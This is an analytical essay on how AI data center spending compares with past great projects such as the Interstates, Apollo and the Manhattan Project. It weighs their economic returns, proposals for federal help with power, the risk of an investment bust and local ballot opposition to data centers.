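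The 30-cent figure deserves some caution. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a draft from two years earlier, put the effect at about $1.60 per dollar, in line with other government spending. Neither version found that new technology spread to nearby firms. The draft also notes that the estimates cover only manufacturing and miss NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers. A comparison between places would also miss any knowledge that reached all of them at once.

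Much higher figures come from studies that NASA paid for in the 1970s. *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending* (Evans, 1976) related national productivity growth from 1960 to 1974 to NASA's research spending, other research spending and two further variables. It estimated that an extra $1 billion for NASA in 1975 would add nothing to output until 1979, when it would add $0.26 billion, rising to $4.26 billion by 1984. The gains through 1984 total $14 billion, which matches the popular claim that every NASA dollar returned $14. If the 1984 gain continued forever, the annual return would be 43%.

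Another popular figure is a return of $23 per dollar. Evans calculated that output would be $23 billion higher in 1984 if NASA received an extra $1 billion every year from 1975. By then the agency would have spent an extra $10 billion, so the ratio divides one year's gain by a tenth of the spending that produced it.

The congressional audit office, the GAO, judged in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977) that Evans had not proved benefits of that size. The Federation of American Scientists objected that such studies assumed NASA research was as productive as other research, but Evans estimated the two separately and found a far larger effect for NASA. The more serious weakness is that the study had only fifteen yearly observations, during which NASA's budget rose and fell once, so anything else that followed roughly the same path could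 have produced the result. NASA's own director of policy development later conceded that the claims of $7 to $14 "did not survive close scrutiny" (Kraemer 1999, in *NASA*).

Whalley suggests judging Apollo by how much people value landing on the moon and returning safely. Based on the economic evidence, that value has to justify most of the program's cost.

The ISS has no accepted rate of return. NASA can count experiments, scientific papers and patents, but these have no common price. Kraemer tried to value NASA patents by dividing research spending by the number of patents, and arrived at $40 million each. That is what the patents cost, so it can't be used to judge whether they were worth it. The station also served purposes that have no market price, including cooperation with Russia and experience of long stays in orbit.

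### What AI data centers must earn

The case for the Interstates rested on their return to society, but data centers have to earn a return for the companies that build them, because those companies owe money to lenders and answer to shareholders. That makes the success of data centers easier to test, but it also means they could benefit the public and still ruin some of their owners.

The Longterm Wiki's page on compute spending states that $1 trillion of yearly revenue would give a 10% return on $5 trillion of investment. But the page also assumes a 20% operating margin, meaning that a fifth of revenue remains as profit after operating costs and depreciation. At that margin, $1 trillion of revenue leaves $200 billion of profit, which is a 4% return. A 10% return would take $500 billion of profit, which requires $2.5 trillion of revenue.

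Even the 4% looks optimistic. If companies bought the $5 trillion of assets over five years, with the same mix and lifetimes as in the opening example, depreciation would reach $700 billion a year. Subtracting that and $200 billion of profit from $1 trillion of revenue would leave only $100 billion for electricity, staff and all other costs.

JPMorgan analysts published a much lower estimate of the required revenue in November 2025. They calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion a year, indefinitely. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, or 77% of that revenue. The bank's figure is therefore enough only if the investment is below $5 trillion or the margin is far above the wiki's 20%. The margin must also cover new chips every few years, since the revenue would stop without them.

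Wachter and Wachter work backward from what companies are spending to what they must expect to earn. They reason that a firm keeps investing until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. With 25% depreciation and a 15% required return, each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year after other costs.

In 2022, before the boom, the five hyperscalers invested $155 billion. If that only replaced the 25% of their capital that wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $2.45 trillion from 2024 through 2027. After depreciation, that would raise their capital to about $1.67 trillion, 2.7 times its old level. This capital must bring in 40 cents per dollar each year, or about $670 billion, of which some $250 billion is the investors' return. In their model, the spending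 makes sense only if AI has also made the sector 2.7 times as productive, which would raise its yearly output from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027.

The calculation shows what managers seem to expect, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter also warn that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each firm may invest as though it will win, so together they build more than customers will pay for. The figures also cover more than AI, since the $155 billion included Amazon's warehouses and other ordinary investment.

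AI revenue is still far below these amounts, though it is growing fast. In early 2026, Microsoft's was running at $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier. Analysts then expected the company to spend about $175 billion on capex in 2026. At the same growth rate, Microsoft's AI revenue would reach about $184 billion a year after two more years and about $410 billion after three. Microsoft also had $627 billion of contracted commercial revenue still to come at the end of March, and Oracle expects its cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion in fiscal 2030.

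Adding such figures together would overstate what final customers pay. When a business buys a service from OpenAI, and OpenAI rents computers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Microsoft may both count the same money as revenue. The contracts also depend on AI developers earning or raising enough to honor them.

So far there are only forecasts of AI's social return, and no data comparable to Fernald's 37 years of industry figures. In Wachter and Wachter's most cautious scenario, AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, and in their most dramatic one it adds 58%. They assumed the odds of further breakthroughs and did not measure them. They contrast their scenarios with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who worked from the tasks AI can perform and arrived at a 0.7% gain in productivity over ten years. Part of any gain would go to customers rather than the data centers' owners, especially if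 competition keeps prices close to costs.

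## How to judge arguments that rest on the comparison

People usually compare AI spending with older projects to argue for something. They want the government to help, think the country could afford to spend more, expect the boom to end badly, or worry about the people who live near the data centers. The comparison gives each argument a premise about the past, but the conclusion also needs premises about AI, and those are often weaker.

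### The government should help build

Some people argue that the United States should use public money and federal authority for AI because it used them to build the Interstates and reach the moon. But Congress paid for the Interstates because tolls would not have repaid the bonds, while private investors are already paying for data centers. Anyone making this argument therefore also needs to show that the data center builders lack something only the government can supply.

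*Compute in America* (2024), a three-part series from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the builders lack electric power. The amount of computing used to train the largest AI models was growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, the institute expected the largest clusters (groups of linked computers working on the same task) to need about a million chips and five gigawatts of power, the output of several large nuclear reactors, by 2030. Its researchers wanted the United States to be able to build such clusters within five years.

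They also forecast that AI would add more than 130 gigawatts to the world's power demand by 2030, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 gigawatts. These numbers exaggerate the gap because one covers the world and the other a single country. The 130 figure is also the highest of five estimates, and the lowest, from Goldman Sachs, is 20. The 30 figure comes from a government outlook published in 2021, before the AI boom. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, power companies planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas plants in 2027 alone that they had not been planning in 2021.

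The evidence that power projects are slow is stronger. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and American companies now add only about 500 miles a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. In *Compute in America*, a talk about the series, Datta (2025) attributes much of the delay to lawsuits, because agencies spend years preparing reviews that will stand up in court. The Cardinal-Hickory line in the Midwest entered the approval process in 2014 and was not finished until 2024.

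The series proposes "Special Compute Zones", areas where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. The Institute for Progress reasons that no company will pay for such strong security on its own, because the cost would put it behind its rivals, but that faster access to power would make the security worth paying for. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make manufacturers fill data centers' orders for turbines and transformers first.

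The Interstates play almost no part in this argument. The overview and the first two parts, one of which is the Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), don't mention them. The third part mentions them once, when it proposes a federal "czar" to coordinate a project "equalling or exceeding the scale of the Apollo Program or Interstate Highway System". Its summary uses a different precedent, Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first vaccine took nine months instead of the usual ten years. Warp Speed is a closer match than the highways because the government worked through private companies and took on some of their risk. The comparison may still give the program too much credit, since Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine came first, accepted a large advance order from it but no money for development.

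The claim about scale is correct. The cost breakdown that Wachter and Wachter cite comes to $41 billion per gigawatt, so about 15 gigawatts of data centers would match Moorhouse's $620 billion for the Interstates. Matching the Interstates' cumulative 9% of GDP would take about 70 gigawatts, and the Institute for Progress hopes for tens to hundreds of gigawatts. But a project's size doesn't show that it needs public help.

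OpenAI (2024) relies on the highway comparison much more directly. In a blueprint published that November, the company asked for a "National Transmission Highway Act" as ambitious as the 1956 law, to expand power lines, fiber-optic cables and gas pipelines. It also asked for special economic zones with faster permits, and for government commitments to buy energy, which would reassure lenders. The comparison works well for power lines. Like a highway, a power line crosses many jurisdictions and is of little use if one of them blocks it, and one proposed line from Kansas to Indiana needs the approval of 1,700 landowners. But the 1956 law also made drivers pay for the roads through the fuel tax, and OpenAI doesn't suggest who should pay for the power lines. If they were funded the way the highways were, heavy users of electricity, including OpenAI's own suppliers, would pay much of the cost.

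Critics can answer that plenty of money is already available, as the hyperscalers' spending plans show. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) opposes subsidies for this reason. Supporters reply that capital is not the bottleneck, and the same study supports this. In its model of a 100-megawatt American data center, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million over the center's life, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled and $338 million if the center lost typical state tax breaks.

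This reply supports faster permits but undercuts the case for public financing. The Institute for Progress wants the financing mainly for technologies not yet proven at scale in the United States, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants. Lenders avoid these because nobody can predict what they will cost. Tech companies hesitate too, because a power plant can take 20 years to pay for itself and AI chips last about four. Public financing seems unnecessary for ordinary gas plants. Berg and Ho put the cost of 7.4 gigawatts of gas power at about $8 billion, while the computers it could run would cost roughly $200 billion. Even if turbine shortages doubled the price of the plants, the companies could afford them.

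Parts of the plan have become policy. In January 2025, President Biden opened federal land to large AI data centers if they brought new clean power and met some security requirements. In July 2025, President Trump replaced that order with Executive Order 14318, which still offered federal land but dropped the clean power condition. It also directed agencies to simplify environmental reviews and offered financial support to large projects. But it left out the central part of the Institute for Progress's proposal, which was to require stronger security in return for this help.

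### The country could afford far more

In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in most mental work. Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, worked out how much computing such a program could buy. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, and the same share of 2025 GDP would be $122 billion. NASA's budget reached 0.8% of GDP at the height of Apollo, which would be $244 billion.

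They assumed that the government would spend the larger amount every year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. If all the hardware then trained a single model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the number of arithmetic operations would be:

*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹*

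The 0.4 accounts for chips reaching only about 40% of their top speed in a large training run, and the 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic running twice as fast. The result is about 5,700 times the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A second estimate, based on the chipmaker Nvidia's expected sales, came to 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

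The estimate of the power required, 7.4 gigawatts, looks low. It seems to be based on the assumption that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws only 40% of its full power. The Institute for Progress assumes a draw of 80%, which would raise the requirement to about 15 gigawatts.

Companies have since reached Apollo-scale spending on AI without a national project. The four largest spenders plan to spend about three times the Apollo-sized budget in 2026. Even on Epoch AI's narrow count of investment inside the United States, AI's share of GDP was 0.8% in early 2026, the same as NASA's at its peak. Apollo is therefore no longer evidence that the country has room to spend more on AI.

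The forecast for 2027 also depended on pooling the country's AI chips, which Berg and Ho thought would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The chips remain divided among rival companies, which use many of them to serve customers instead of training models. Hardware prices are also rising, so a dollar may now buy less computing than the formula assumes. Berg and Ho described what a national project could do and did not predict that one would happen, so they would not be proved wrong if no 2 × 10²⁹ training run happens by the end of 2027.

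A share of GDP shows what a country could pay, but money can't immediately buy chips that factories have no capacity to make. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of extra demand on prices and the risk that a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips. The Manhattan Project got around wartime shortages by getting priority over other buyers, and the Defense Production Act would allow a national AI project to do the same today. But this would take chips and turbines away from others, and total supply grows only when manufacturers expand. The argument also depends on more computing being worth more than whatever else the money could buy, which past spending on the moon or the atomic bomb can't establish.

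### The boom is dangerous

The Interstates are a poor guide to how the AI boom might end, because fuel tax receipts limited how fast the government could build. Private investment booms are better precedents. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) compares AI with two of them. Slok is chief economist at Apollo Global Management, an investment firm unrelated to the moon program.

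| Investment boom | Peak share of GDP | Fastest rise, in points of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom, late 1990s | 1.2% (2000) | about 0.15 |
| Housing, 2000s | 6.6% (2005) | 0.5 |
| Hyperscaler capex | 3.1% (forecast for 2027) | 0.85 |

Slok warns that AI spending, which is rising by 0.85 points a year, could fall at a similar pace if demand for AI disappoints. In the housing bust, investment fell about twice as fast as it had risen, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and this drop made the recession severe.

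The telecom bust did less damage to the economy. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. Two of the biggest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. But telecom investment had risen by only 0.4 percentage points of GDP, and Slok links its fall to the mildest recession since the Second World War. The cable also outlasted the companies that laid it, so later owners could use it when traffic caught up. An AI bust would leave less behind, because chips lose their value quickly.

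The 0.85 figure is partly a forecast. Slok measures the rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027. On Vanguard's figures, capex will reach about 2.4% in 2026. The rise to that level is more than half of the total increase and has largely happened. The rest depends on analysts being right about 2027.

Slok's comparison also overstates how much an AI bust would directly reduce American output, because it includes spending abroad and on imported servers. Suppose 70% of the money is spent in the United States and 40% of that pays for buildings and other things produced there. A fall in spending of 0.85 points would then reduce GDP by only about a quarter of a point. Building a house uses mostly American labor, so the housing bust reduced output much more per dollar of lost investment. Long-term contracts would also slow the fall in AI spending, although companies that kept paying for equipment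 they no longer needed would be in worse financial trouble.

A bust could do more harm through the financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such links make trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

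The Bank said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had coped well with recent market swings, and it did not predict a crash. The hyperscalers also have large profits from older businesses, which many of the telecom companies lacked. The warning is more worrying for lenders to smaller data center operators and AI developers, which have less to fall back on if revenue comes late.

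### Great projects harm the people in their path

As highway construction displaced more households, residents of several cities opposed it. In 1959, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted against seven planned freeways. In 1970, the governor of Massachusetts halted most new highway building around Boston, and in 1973 Congress allowed money for canceled urban Interstates to go to public transit instead. In *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that freeway planners were so enthusiastic about the car that they cut through poor and especially Black neighborhoods and made alternatives such as transit harder to build. Salvaggio fears that governments will favor AI in the same way unless the public has a say first.

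Many communities did have a say on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), though Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) gives 13 states. Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). They won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters' concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026).

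Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters overall opposed data centers. That figure doesn't measure national opinion. Citizens, not officials, had proposed more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organized.

The dispute over data centers resembles the freeway revolts because neighbors bear the harms while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Race is also a factor in both. Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, and notes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color. But data centers seldom require destroying whole neighborhoods. Their neighbors complain mostly about electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution, which companies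 can reduce or pay for more easily than they could replace a demolished community.

Local bans also work differently for data centers than for freeways. When a city refused a freeway, it left a gap in the network, and traffic could not use a road in another state instead. A data center that trains AI models can go almost anywhere with enough power, so a town that rejects one may only send it to a town with less political influence. A ban also doesn't fully protect residents from higher electricity bills, because a data center in the next county may draw on the same grid. State regulators have more power over bills. Ruddock reports that in Georgia, where data centers had made bills an election issue in 2025, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities.

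These votes conflict with the Institute for Progress's plan. The institute recommends federal land for Special Compute Zones partly because local governments have little control there. It also suggests that the Defense Production Act could override local zoning, and that some environmental reviews be classified as secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. These measures would speed up construction by removing the kind of local influence that freeway opponents fought to gain.

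The main objection to giving neighbors a veto is that a few thousand people could block something that benefits millions. The Interstates brought large economic gains, and some towns would probably have refused them. But if the gains are so large, developers can afford to share them. At $550 million for a year's delay, the developer of a 100-megawatt data center could offer each person in a town of 10,000 up to $55,000 for a deal that saved a full year, without losing money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a similar bargain: faster approval for developers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or commit to paying taxes.
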